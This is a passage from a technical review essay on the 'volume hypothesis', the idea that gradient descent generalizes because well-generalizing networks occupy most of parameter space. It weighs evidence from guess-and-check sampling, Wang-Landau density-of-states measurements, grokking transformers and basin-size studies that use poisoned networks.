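Alexander and colleagues suggest that confounding factors may explain why depth hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments, since much other evidence shows that deep networks generalize well. But both results could be right, because depth helps in matrix sensing only when the target suits the weight prior.

A very deep linear factorization almost always produces a nearly rank-one matrix. This is ideal if the hidden matrix has rank one, but if the hidden matrix has two equally strong components, the factorization will hardly ever produce anything close to it. Guess and check still improved with depth in the rank-two experiments, but those stopped at ten layers. At that depth, with a width of 5 and assuming the long-run rate above, the second component of a random product is still about a quarter as strong as the first, so the preference for rank one isn't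 yet overwhelming.

On rank-two matrices, gradient descent did worse at larger depths. Alexander and colleagues found that its solutions had a lower effective rank than the hidden matrix. With only 22 measurements, gradient descent could fit the data with a matrix that was too simple.

The two theorems also use different weight priors. Both scale the weights to keep signals steady as the width grows, but only the depth theorem also rescales the whole product to have a norm of one, which is the norm of the hidden matrix. This gives guess and check some information about the answer. The rescaling probably isn't why depth helps, because guess and check also improved with depth in experiments without it. Rescaling also wouldn't help a very wide factorization much, because the unmeasured part of the matrix would be about the right size but would still point in a random direction.

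A preference for low rank makes no difference to a linear network on Peleg and Hein's tasks. With two classes, the network's decision depends only on the difference between its two outputs, which amounts to one weight per pixel. These weights form a single row, so their rank is at most one. If the layers have Gaussian weights, the row is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the depth. Adding layers to a linear network would therefore not change the test accuracy of guess and check on these tasks. The harm from depth that Peleg and Hein measured must come from something the depth theorem leaves out, such as ReLUs or convolutional layers.

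ReLUs are a good candidate. In a very wide fully connected network without offsets, a hidden layer of ReLUs changes a correlation of ρ between two inputs into

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ × (π − arccos ρ)) / π,

which is always closer to 1. Take one pair of images with a correlation of 0.8 and another with 0.4. After four hidden layers, the correlations are about 0.88 and 0.75. The second pair starts three times as far from perfect correlation as the first and ends only about twice as far. Depth therefore makes all images look more alike to a random network and blurs the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs.

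This could account for both effects on guess and check. Deeper random networks are more likely to give every image the same label, which lowers their chance of fitting. Those that do fit also have less basis for classifying new images, because similarity to the training images has less influence on their outputs. The calculation doesn't cover LeNet or the small ResNet, so it only suggests an explanation.

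Peleg and Hein instead take the falling chance of a fit as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. Their data are compatible with either explanation, but Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth, which favors the explanation based on constant answers. Counting how often random LeNets of each depth give all the training images the same label would help settle the question. This would take little compute, because none of the networks would have to fit the training data.

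## What happens with more data and larger networks

Peleg and Hein's evidence that SGD beats guess and check comes almost entirely from two-class training sets of 32 images or fewer. Guess and check is too slow to test whether the advantage holds with more data, and the local searches that Chiang and colleagues used for larger tasks don't measure volume. Several groups have since measured it with a method from statistical physics. Two found that typical low-loss networks generalize better than trained ones. Pakman and colleagues found that typical networks that fit the training data generalize worse than trained ones, but the difference shrinks as the training set grows.

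### What each extra example costs

Fitting 30 two-class examples by coin flips takes 2³⁰ draws on average, or about a billion. With ten classes it takes 10³⁰ draws, and a computer making a billion draws per second would need about 30 trillion years.

For random networks, how long the search takes depends on how well they generalize. Take all the random networks that fit *n* examples. Averaged over the possible next examples, the fraction of them that also get the next one right is simply their average test accuracy. So, if *p*(*n*) is the chance that a single draw fits *n* examples, then on average

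*p*(*n* + 1) = *p*(*n*) × (average test accuracy of random networks that fit *n* examples).

At 50% accuracy, each extra example doubles the length of the search. At 80%, it adds only a quarter.

Random LeNets that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 had about 83% test accuracy. Even if accuracy stayed at that level, fitting 128 images, as Peleg and Hein did with these two digits, would take only about a billion times as many draws as fitting 16. Accuracy probably improves with more images, so the real factor is probably smaller.

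With ten classes, the same relationship makes guess and check infeasible. In the smallest network that Pakman and colleagues studied, random networks that fit 300 images of digits have a test accuracy of 66.6%, and those that fit 600 have 75.0%. If accuracy stays below 66.6% between 30 and 300 images, and below 75.0% between 300 and 600, the 570 extra images multiply the number of draws needed by at least 10⁸⁵. The network's architecture still helps enormously, because guessing each label at random would multiply the number by 10⁵⁷⁰.

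The volume hypothesis concerns only shares of the volume of networks that fit the training data, and one can estimate these shares without knowing the total volume. As Fan and colleagues note, the hypothesis includes no prediction about how the absolute volume changes with the size of the training set, so the shrinking volume isn't evidence against it.

### Wang-Landau sampling

The Wang-Landau algorithm, which two physicists published in 2001, changes a few of the network's weights after a failed draw instead of drawing a new network. A plain random walk of this kind would spend almost all its time among the most common networks, which fit badly. The algorithm therefore makes it harder to enter regions that the walk has visited often, and records how much harder. That record becomes an estimate of the density of states, *g*(*A*, *Q*), the volume of weight settings with training accuracy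 *A* and test accuracy *Q*.

Listing every network instead would be hopeless even for tiny ones. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, consider a single unit with 100 weights that can each be −1 or 1. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and going through them at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm to measure how many settings give each level of training error. Pakman and colleagues added test accuracy, which the volume hypothesis is about. Their networks also have weights of −1 or 1, so volume is just a count of settings. The procedure runs as follows:

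1. Start from some network. Set the estimate of log *g* to zero for every combination of training and test accuracy (each combination is a *bin*), and set an increment to 1.
2. Flip a few weights at random, and run the changed network on all the training and test images to find its bin, (*A*′, *Q*′).
3. Accept the change with probability *g*(*A*, *Q*) / *g*(*A*′, *Q*′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise undo it.
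4. Add the increment to log *g* for the bin that the walk is now in, and count one visit to that bin.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly (for example, when every bin has at least 80% of the average number), halve the increment, clear the counts and carry on. Stop when the increment is tiny.

The large increment used early on makes the estimates crude but moves the walk quickly into new bins, and the smaller increment used later refines the estimates. Pakman and colleagues flipped three to nine weights at a time and stopped once the increment had fallen to 2⁻¹⁷.

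An invented example shows why this works better than drawing weights at random until they fit. Take a network with 30 weights of −1 or 1, each of which decides the label of one training example. Only one of the 2³⁰ settings gets all 30 labels right, and 30 settings get exactly 29 right. The walk flips one weight at a time. From a setting with one mistake, it has a 1 in 30 chance of picking the weight that caused the mistake, and the algorithm always accepts that flip because perfect fits are rarer. From the perfect fit, every flip creates a mistake, but once the estimates are correct, the algorithm accepts such a flip only 1 time in 30. The walk therefore spends as much time at the perfect fit as at all 30 settings with one mistake combined.

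The same balance holds at every level from 0 correct labels to 30, so the walk spends about one step in 31 at the perfect fit, whereas guess and check would find it once in a billion draws. The algorithm never has to estimate a ratio larger than 30 between neighboring levels. The ratios from 15 correct labels up to 30 multiply to 155 million, which is how much rarer the perfect fit is than a setting that gets 15 right.

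The walk's path depends on the test labels, so the algorithm can measure networks but isn't a fair way to train them. It also gives only ratios between volumes unless it covers every possible accuracy, when the volumes must add up to the known number of settings, which fixes their sizes. Pakman and colleagues covered only networks with at most five training mistakes and a 10-point range of test accuracy around the peak, so their curves show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit the training data, but not how rare those networks are.

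To save time, "Guess and check" split the range of test accuracy into overlapping windows and ran a separate walk in each. With 300 digits, for instance, one walk covered 62.0% to 65.9% and the next covered 64.0% to 67.9%. Walks in neighboring windows occasionally swapped networks, and the overlaps made it possible to join the results from each window into one curve.

### Forty points on a spiral

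*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), an early use of the method, compared typical networks with trained ones on a toy task. The training set is 20 black and 20 red dots that form the two arms of a spiral, and the network predicts a dot's color from its position. The networks have three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units, and between 116 and 258 parameters. Zhang limited each parameter to a fixed range to keep the total volume finite.

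For each training loss, Zhang averaged test accuracy over all the networks with that loss, weighted by their volume. Zhang then compared this average with the accuracy of 100 networks trained to the same loss using Adam, without splitting the data into batches.

| Hidden layers | Trained, 2,000 steps | Typical at the same loss | Trained, 5,000 steps | Typical at the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
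| 3 layers of 6 units | 71% | 83% | 74% | 85% |
| 3 layers of 8 units | 73% | 85% | 77% | 87% |
| 4 layers of 6 units | 73% | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 4 layers of 8 units | 74% | 86% | 78% | 87% |

On this task, the trained networks were 9 to 12 points worse than typical networks with the same loss, so gradient descent's own bias was harmful.

Peleg and Hein found the reverse, though 40 training points is hardly more than their usual maximum of 32, so the amount of data can't be the only thing that determines which method does better. Training quality may also matter, since Peleg and Hein showed that a badly set up optimizer can make random networks look good. Zhang used one learning rate throughout, and training for 3,000 more steps raised the trained networks' accuracy by 2 to 4 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for typical networks at the new, lower losses, so better training might have closed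 more of the gap.

Zhang also looked at all the networks that fit the 40 points, whatever their loss. Adding layers moved the peak of the volume toward higher test accuracy, and widening the layers moved it toward lower accuracy. The table doesn't isolate the effect of width, because its wider networks also reached lower losses. So although typical accuracy in the table is as high or higher with eight units, this doesn't necessarily contradict the result for width.

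### Larger networks and lower losses

Random changes to the weights are an inefficient way to explore a large network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, instead simulate the weights as if they were the positions of moving particles. If *S* is the current estimate of the log volume at the walk's training loss and test accuracy, each weight *w* has the acceleration

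−∂*S*/∂*w*.

This pushes the network toward losses and accuracies with a low estimated volume, which the walk has visited least. Friction and random kicks keep the particles at a steady average speed. Test accuracy changes in jumps, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation that has a slope. The method uses the gradient of the loss only to move through the space of networks. If the simulation runs long enough to converge, the volumes don't depend on how the walk moved.

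Yang and colleagues applied this to four kinds of task: arithmetic, tables of real-world data, images and language. The networks had between 362 and 1,005,001 parameters. At each training loss, they found the test performance that took up the most volume in parameter space and compared it with the performance of networks trained by SGD or Adam. The high-volume networks generally did better. They call this the *high-entropy advantage*, because physicists call the logarithm of a volume its entropy. In the journal version of April 2026, they conclude that at low training loss, networks that generalize take up more of the parameter space than those that don't. Pakman and colleagues describe the same results a little more cautiously, saying that the volume peaks at test performance similar to or better than that of well-optimized SGD.

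The comparison is between networks with the same training loss, as in Chiang and colleagues' loss bins, whereas Peleg and Hein averaged over networks without matching their loss. Both results could therefore hold for the same architecture and data. A network trained by SGD might generalize better than a typical network that fits the training data, but no better than a typical network with an equally low loss.

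The high-entropy advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks of different sizes may need different optimizers. The advantage is the difference in accuracy between typical networks and trained ones, so it could shrink with width because trained networks get better or because typical networks get worse. Peleg and Hein's experiments support the first explanation, since width improved the results of SGD but didn't change those of guess and check. Zhang's spiral experiments give some support to the second, because width lowered the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data.

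The distinction matters for large models, which are usually wide. If networks trained by gradient descent improve with width only until they match typical networks, volume would predict the accuracy of wide networks well. If they keep improving, they would overtake typical networks, as they did in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Typical networks would lose their advantage in both cases, so its disappearance doesn't show which one is right.

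### A transformer that generalizes late

In *grokking*, a network gets every training example right early on, stays close to chance on the test set for a long time, and then suddenly does well on it. Before that improvement, gradient descent has found networks that fit the training data but generalize badly, so grokking is a good case for testing whether fitting networks that generalize better take up more volume in parameter space.

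Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured volumes for a one-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It receives two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 66, and has to give the remainder when a formula in *x* and *y* is divided by 67. Half of the 4,489 possible pairs were used for training and the rest for testing.

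With the formulas *x* + *y* and *x*² + *y*, training showed grokking. At the low losses where the trained network had only memorized its examples, the networks that took up the most volume generalized far better. This gap was much larger than those Yang and colleagues had reported. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the trained network never generalized, and neither did typical networks with a low loss. Networks in a few regions of weight space reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing, but these regions were too small to matter. More volume therefore helps only if the architecture suits the task, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had found with random-looking target functions.

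Zhang, Shang and colleagues found that the volume at a given low loss didn't dip between memorizing and generalizing. Such a dip could have left an optimizer stuck even if volume favored networks that generalize, because the optimizer would have had to pass through very rare networks to reach them. The researchers attribute the delay in generalizing to slow movement, since the gradients are very small once the loss is low. They compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves and then settles extremely slowly.

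They also repeated the measurement with the overall size of the weights fixed, a known way to prevent grokking. This removed most of the difference between trained and typical networks, and the training path stayed only slightly below the typical ones. The results showed no clear trend across three network widths, unlike in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

These findings led to an experimental optimizer called WanD, which moves the weights as the sampling method does but uses only the training loss. On the addition task, WanD and Adam with weight decay (a steady pull toward smaller weights) both generalized after about 2,000 steps, but WanD did so with almost no delay after fitting the training data. It used no weight decay, and its weights grew large. This suggests that looking for high-volume networks at low loss can be enough to find good ones, without using the test set. But WanD still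 follows gradients, and Zhang, Shang and colleagues have tested it only on arithmetic, where it is unstable near the point of generalization.

Measuring volume took far more computing than training did. The map for addition took about 6,000 hours of graphics-processor time, while Adam solved the task in about two and a half minutes on one processor.

### From 30 examples to 600

Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets, while Yang and colleagues had used larger ones. To see whether this explained the opposite results, Pakman's group measured what happens at training set sizes in between.

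The tasks are to classify the ten digits of MNIST and the ten kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of the same size and format. The training sets contain 30, 300 or 600 images, divided equally among the classes. The base network has one convolutional layer with six filters, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs, for a total of 75,958 weights. A deeper version adds a second convolutional layer, bringing the total to 76,282 weights, and a wider version has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

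Gradient descent can't take small steps when every weight must be −1 or 1, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which adjusts a real number for each weight and uses only its sign when the network runs. They trained with Adam, both on the whole training set at once and in small batches. To estimate the test accuracy of random sampling, they used the accuracy at which the density of states peaks among networks with no training errors. The density falls so fast on both sides of the peak that a random network with no training errors would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value.

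These are the test accuracies for the base network on MNIST:

| Training images | Random fitting networks | Full-batch gradient descent | Small-batch SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Randomly sampled networks that fit the training set gained 46.5 points from the extra data, compared with 29.8 for networks trained with full-batch gradient descent. The random networks' improvement can't come from an optimizer, because random sampling doesn't use one. More training images rule out more of the bad networks, so those that remain are better.

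The peak also became sharper with more data, in all three architectures and on both datasets. With 30 images, fitting networks vary widely in how well they generalize, so test accuracy can depend heavily on which one the optimizer finds. With 600, most of the fitting volume lies within a narrow range of test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that optimizer bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

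### Whether the gap is closing

Full-batch gradient descent's lead on this task fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. But accuracy can't go above 100%, so the lead would shrink even if both methods cut their errors at the same rate. For example, if one method's error falls from 60% to 20% and the other's from 30% to 10%, the gap falls from 30 points to 10, though the first method still makes twice as many mistakes.

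Dividing the error rate of random fitting networks by that of trained networks avoids this problem. A ratio of 1 would mean the two are equally accurate.

| Training images | Lead of full-batch gradient descent | Ratio of errors | Lead of small-batch SGD | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30.2 points | 1.73 | 27.4 points | 1.62 |
| 300 | 16.6 points | 1.99 | 11.7 points | 1.54 |
| 600 | 13.5 points | 2.17 | 6.7 points | 1.37 |

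Random fitting networks fell further behind full-batch gradient descent but caught up with small-batch SGD. The two comparisons disagree because SGD did worse than full-batch training at every size on this task and varied a lot between runs. With 300 images, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points. SGD may have been a weaker baseline here, in which case its falling ratio is weak evidence of what gradients can add.

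Three networks, two datasets and two forms of training give twelve comparisons. In all twelve, the trained networks' lead in points was smaller at 600 images than at 30. The ratio of the random fitting networks' error to the trained networks' error fell in seven comparisons and rose in the other five, all of which were on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, random fitting networks narrowed the gap by both measures. For the deeper network, their error went from 1.46 times that of full-batch gradient descent at 30 images to 1.19 times at 600.

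In four of the twelve comparisons, the lead grew again between 300 and 600 images. Three of these increases were about a point or less, which could easily be noise. In the fourth, full-batch gradient descent's lead in the deeper network on MNIST went from 8.3 points back up to 12.6.

Both forms of gradient-based training did better with 300 images than random sampling did with 600, in every network and on both datasets. So at this scale, switching from random sampling to gradient descent helped more than doubling the training set.

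These measures don't settle what would happen with 6,000 or 60,000 images, but they do show that the architecture accounts for a growing share of the generalization as the training set grows. On MNIST with the base network, random networks that fit the training images achieved 38% of full-batch gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 images and 83% with 600. This percentage could approach 100% even if the random networks kept making twice as many errors as the trained ones, because 98% and 99% accuracy are almost equally far above chance.

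### How far this reconciles the experiments

Data size explains part of the disagreement, but random fitting networks never caught up with gradient descent in these experiments. Full-batch gradient descent always led by at least 5.4 points. A trend toward a smaller lead doesn't explain why Yang and colleagues found high-volume networks that did better than trained ones.

Pakman and colleagues count every network with no training errors, while Yang and colleagues compare networks at the same low loss, which may explain more of the difference between their results. In experiments by Chiang and colleagues and by Zhang, random networks with lower loss had better test accuracy, so counting only low-loss networks would probably raise the accuracy of random sampling on MNIST as well. Measuring volume in the same network at zero training error and at SGD's loss, with several sizes of training set,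 would test this and separate the effect of more data from the effect of lower loss.

Width and depth also had different effects than in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Doubling the width of the hidden layer raised the accuracy of random fitting networks by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of the six settings and made practically no difference in the other. Adding a convolutional layer helped them in three settings and hurt them in three, though it lowered the accuracy of networks trained with full-batch gradient descent in all six. Pakman and colleagues think these discrepancies depend on the particular networks and datasets. The changes to the architecture were also modest, with the deeper network having only 324 more weights than the base network.

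Weights of −1 and 1 make the counting possible but limit what one can conclude about ordinary networks. They make training harder, because BinaryConnect only approximates the effect of a small step. Gradient descent might outperform random sampling by more if both used continuous weights.

The estimates for random networks are also uncertain. Pakman and colleagues show how much the curve varies between repeated runs for the deeper network with 30 digits, but they give no margin of error for the individual accuracies. They chose the 10-point range for each curve by trial and error, so they could have missed a separate peak far outside it. With 600 digits, the base network's curve peaks at 75.0%, which is 13.5 points below gradient descent's 88.5%. The range is too narrow to include both, so the curve doesn't show how rare it is for a random network to do as well as the trained ones.

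### The largest tests so far

With 300 or 600 images, each of Pakman and colleagues' measurements took between 274 and 645 hours (almost four weeks) on four or six graphics processors. For the base network with 600 digits, each walk made about 457 million steps. That is far fewer than the 10⁸⁵ draws that guess and check would need, but every step runs the network on all 10,000 test images. Networks with more weights or more training data also took longer to converge.

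The simulated-particle method can handle larger networks and more data. The computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights, and Yang and colleagues' largest network had about a million. Their most demanding image test used a ResNet and 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, one-twentieth of the usual training set. Zhang, Shang and colleagues used about as many training examples for their addition task and sampled all of the hundreds of thousands of weights in their transformer.

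There is much less evidence for language. Yang and colleagues kept a transformer's encoder fixed and sampled only the final part, which turns the encoder's output into a prediction. Fixed encoders normally come from earlier training with gradient descent, so this test can't show whether a transformer with random weights throughout would generalize if it fit the same text. No one appears to have measured the density of states for a complete language model, or for an image model trained on a full-sized dataset. A model with a billion weights is small by current standards, but it has a thousand times as many as the largest network in these experiments.

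## Whether volume is why gradient descent generalizes

Measurements of volume show which networks are common among those that fit the training data, but not how gradient descent ends up at one of them. To conclude that gradient descent generalizes *because of* volume, one needs two premises:

1. Among fitting networks, those that generalize well take up most of the volume.
2. Gradient descent lands in a region of fitting networks with a probability roughly proportional to the region's volume.

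If both premises are true, gradient descent will usually find a network that generalizes well, and volume will be the reason. Guess and check tests only the first premise. It samples by volume by design, so its results can't show whether gradient descent does too.

### What average accuracy leaves open

Methods with the same average accuracy can still find different functions. Two networks with 84% accuracy on a two-class task might make the same mistakes and agree on every image. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 73% of images (0.84² + 0.16²).

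A better test would compare the networks' predictions image by image. If SGD sampled functions by volume, an SGD network and a random fitting network would agree, on average, as often as two random fitting networks do. Less agreement would mean SGD was finding different functions, even if the accuracies matched.

Volume could still play a large role even if SGD finds more accurate networks than random sampling does. In Peleg and Hein's main comparison, randomly sampled networks that fit the training data achieved most of SGD's improvement over chance. SGD might find solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, with an extra preference for those that generalize better.

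But volume can't always be the reason gradient descent generalizes. In the wide matrix factorizations studied in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, the first premise fails, because typical matrices that fit the data do no better than chance. Gradient descent from tiny starting weights still recovers the hidden matrix.

### Why the second premise can't be exact

Peleg and Hein's results also count against a strict version of the second premise. Rescaling the starting weights changed SGD's test accuracy considerably but hardly affects how volume is divided among functions, so SGD can't have been sampling functions by volume both before and after rescaling. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD samples functions roughly as the posterior does, but Peleg and Hein object that the argument relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

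Scherlis and Belrose use a toy model to show that gradient descent doesn't sample evenly even within a single basin. If a bowl-shaped loss curves ten times as sharply in one direction as in another, the region below a given loss is √10, or about 3.2, times as wide in the gentle direction, and random draws from it spread out in the same proportion. Gradient descent moves much faster in the steep direction. By the time it has brought the starting points 39% closer to the bottom in the gentle direction, it has brought them 99.3% closer in the steep one. If they started equally spread out in both directions, they are now 90 times as spread out in the gentle direction as in the steep one.

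The premise might still hold approximately between basins. Full-batch gradient descent involves no chance after the starting weights are drawn, so the probability of ending in a region is exactly the volume of the starting points that lead there. This set of starting points is the region's *catchment*, like the land that drains into a lake. For the second premise to hold, large regions of fitting networks must have proportionally large catchments. This needs evidence, because a small region could also have a large catchment. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behavior, which would test the premise almost directly, but they leave this for future work.

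### Separating volume from the optimizer's preference

Scherlis and Belrose also give a way to state how much of the work volume does. Take two regions *A* and *B* with similarly low training loss, such as networks that generalize well and networks that don't. The odds that training ends in *A* rather than *B* are

*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) = [volume of *A* / volume of *B*] × [density in *A* / density in *B*],

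where a region's density is the probability that training ends there divided by the region's volume. If training samples purely by volume, the second ratio is 1. Scherlis and Belrose propose a weaker hypothesis, that the volume ratio still matters more than the density ratio at the end of training.

Whether this is true can depend on which networks one compares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that very good networks take up 10% of the fitting volume and mediocre ones take up the other 90%, but SGD finds a very good one 90% of the time. The volume ratio is 1 to 9 and the odds are 9 to 1, so the density ratio must be 81. In this case, SGD's bias toward very good networks outweighs their smaller volume. Now suppose that networks that get almost every test image wrong are 10¹⁰⁰ times rarer than very good ones. That volume ratio alone is enough to explain why SGD never finds such a bad network.

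So volume could explain why gradient descent avoids terrible networks without explaining why the networks it finds generalize better than a typical network that fits the training data. Most measurements of volume around trained networks address the first question, because they compare ordinary networks with deliberately bad ones.

### Thirteen optimizers and two kinds of basin

Huang and colleagues had two main reasons for thinking that the loss landscape matters more than the optimizer. One was that all thirteen optimization methods they tried succeeded, including two that didn't use gradients. ProxProp, for example, chooses its direction by solving a series of least-squares problems.

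This doesn't show that any of the methods samples by volume, since their catchments could be similar to each other but differ from the regions' volumes. Huang and colleagues also note that the methods performed differently. Those differences would disappear if every method sampled strictly by volume at the same loss.

Their other reason was that networks with lower test accuracy had smaller basins. They measured the basins around ordinary networks and around networks poisoned by different amounts, which gave them a range of test accuracies to compare.

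On photographs of house numbers, the good basins had at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the bad ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, about the size of the one used on CIFAR-10, the good basins would need to be only 9% wider in every direction to produce that ratio.

Huang and colleagues explain the difference with the boundary between classes. In a toy problem with two spiral arms, the ordinary network's boundary stays far from the training points. The poisoned network's boundary winds between them and encloses some in small, isolated regions. A small change to the weights moves the boundary, and the poisoned network then misclassifies training points that the ordinary network still gets right.

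Huang and colleagues also tested the idea by designing a problem whose sensible solution has a narrow basin. The red and blue points form rings, and a circle separates the colors. SGD found the circle when the gap between the inner rings was wide. When the gap was narrow, SGD instead drew a boundary around individual red points and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. This would happen if gradient descent favored large basins, but also if it favored wide margins for reasons unrelated to volume, as it provably does in linear models. Narrowing the gap changes both the margin and the volume, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

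### Measuring behavior instead of loss

Scherlis and Belrose measured a different volume around each trained network. Instead of asking how far the weights can move before training loss rises, they asked how far they can move before the network's outputs change. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random direction from the trained network.
2. Search for the distance at which the outputs differ from the original ones by an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Changing a two-way prediction from 50% to 57% is a difference of about this size.
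3. Add up the prior probability along that line, giving more weight to points farther out because there is more space there.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

The average is very likely far too low, because random sampling almost never finds the few longest directions. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by using information that the Adam optimizer already stores during training to sample flatter directions more often, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Large overestimates are very unlikely, since the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^*m* is at most 1 in 10^*m*.

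They applied the method to a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, a ConvNeXt image network with 3.4 million, and the language model Pythia 31M. They tested the effect of poisoning on ConvNeXt and found that, at the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller estimated volume than the ordinary one, with or without the improved sampling. The same was true when they measured outputs only on clean training images, where both networks behaved well.

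The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time that its performance on ordinary held-out images diverged sharply from its performance on the poisoned images. Volume usually falls during training because a network that has learned more has more behavior to preserve. A network can therefore have a large volume simply because it has learned little, so comparing volumes is informative only between networks that fit the training data similarly well.

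These results agree with the volume hypothesis but are a weak test of the second premise. In practice the estimates are lower bounds, so the smaller estimate doesn't have to belong to the smaller volume. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth. And even if poisoned networks are rarer, ordinary gradient descent might avoid them for some other reason.

Scherlis and Belrose point out that volume might also explain why optimizers such as Adam often generalize worse than SGD. They suggest that these optimizers partly undo the architecture's uneven mapping from weights to functions, and so lose some of its preference for simple functions. If so, an optimizer that undid the unevenness completely should generalize quite badly, which someone could test.

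### Better networks in smaller basins

In poisoning experiments, networks that generalize better also have larger basins, but Fan and colleagues found a case where they don't. They trained networks on different amounts of correctly labeled data, then measured every network's basin using only the smaller training set.

A network in a small, or *sharp*, basin can generalize better than one in a larger basin. For example, a network trained on 60 MNIST digits had 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 had 97.7%. Both fit the 60 digits. But when Fan and colleagues measured the basins using only the loss on those 60, the more accurate network had the smaller basin. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers and clothing.

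This is better evidence for the second premise than poisoning is. With 60 digits, gradient descent found the larger basin even though the smaller one held a much better network. It didn't have the other 59,940 images, so no one would expect it to find the better network reliably. The result again doesn't show that gradient descent found the larger basin because of its volume.

Volume may also explain why more data helps. Each extra image rules out some weight settings, so basins shrink, and the basins of networks that get the new images wrong shrink fastest or disappear. A relatively small basin can then become the largest one left. In the image experiments, the radius of the basin that training found fell as a power of the number of examples. For the MNIST network, going from 60 to 60,000 images cut the radius to about 28% of its original value. Because the network has roughly 235,000 parameters,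 this divides the volume by about 10¹²⁹⁰⁰⁰.

For a fixed training set, larger basins still tended to go with better generalization. Small batches led to larger basins and higher accuracy than large batches. Sharpness-aware minimization, a version of gradient descent that looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has low loss, also led to larger basins and higher accuracy. Basin size is therefore a useful guide when comparing training methods on the same data, but misleading when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data.

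The pattern did not hold for the spiral arms or modular arithmetic. With enough data, the network that training found no longer had the largest basin. Fan and colleagues argue that this could still fit the volume hypothesis if there are many such small basins. That may be right, but if the hypothesis allows for both large basins and many small ones, measuring individual basins can't refute it unless someone also counts them.

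Fan and colleagues treat the first premise as largely established, and cite Peleg and Hein's experiments among those confirming that random networks generalize like trained ones. But Peleg and Hein concluded the opposite once they gave SGD suitable starting weights.

### From one basin to the total

Measurements around trained networks estimate the size of a basin but not the number of basins like it, and they cover only basins already found. On the house numbers, bad basins would have to outnumber good ones by more than 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ to make up for being smaller. That ratio may be possible, because the dataset's 531,000 extra images, in ten classes, can be labeled in 10⁵³¹'⁰⁰⁰ ways, almost all of them bad, although the network may not be able to produce most of those labelings. The size of individual basins therefore doesn't settle whether good or bad basins have more total volume.

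Poisoned networks may also be unusual among bad networks, because gradient descent found them by minimizing a loss that rewarded mistakes. More ordinary bad networks could have larger basins.

Fan and colleagues point out that test loss can vary greatly within a basin of low training loss. In one of their modular arithmetic experiments, they continued training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. Training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically and the measured volume shrank. Zhang, Shang and colleagues had found that typical low-loss transformers generalize well on a similar task. These results can both be true if each network that generalizes has less volume around it, but there are enough of these networks that their total volume is larger.

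Guess and check avoids the counting problem, but only on very small training sets.

### Is volume a circular explanation?

Even if both premises were true, Pakman and colleagues would still object that volume is either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation.

The charge of tautology is easiest to see for guess and check. Its average test accuracy is the average test accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, weighted by volume. So saying that guess and check generalizes because most of these networks, by volume, generalize repeats the fact that needs explaining.

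The other objection is that a training set alone doesn't determine which networks generalize well. Suppose the 16 training images of 0s and 7s keep their labels, but the correct answer for every other image is reversed. The same networks still fit the training set, and each function still has the same volume, but the average accuracy of random networks that fit the training set falls from 82.8% to 17.2%.

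Simplicity bias, which Pakman and colleagues would start from instead, doesn't have this problem, because one can measure it before choosing a task.

The best reply is that volume can be a necessary step in an explanation without being its starting point. Simplicity bias describes networks with random weights, so explaining why gradient descent finds simple functions also requires an account of how training chooses among the networks that fit the data. The second premise is one such account. It isn't a tautology, since it could be false, and its strict form is false.

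Defenders of the volume explanation can also specify the task, as Buzaglo and colleagues do by assuming a narrow teacher. "Good" then has a definite meaning, and the large volume of good networks is a result rather than an assumption. Scherlis and Belrose measure volume without test labels. They compare a network's outputs only with its own earlier outputs, so they could have found that the poisoned network had the larger volume.

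Part of the objection still holds under this reply. Volume explains generalization only on tasks that suit the architecture, and something else, such as simplicity, explains why they suit it. Volume is left to explain why training finds the functions the architecture is biased toward, and that explanation depends on the less well-tested premise.

### What test accuracy can't distinguish

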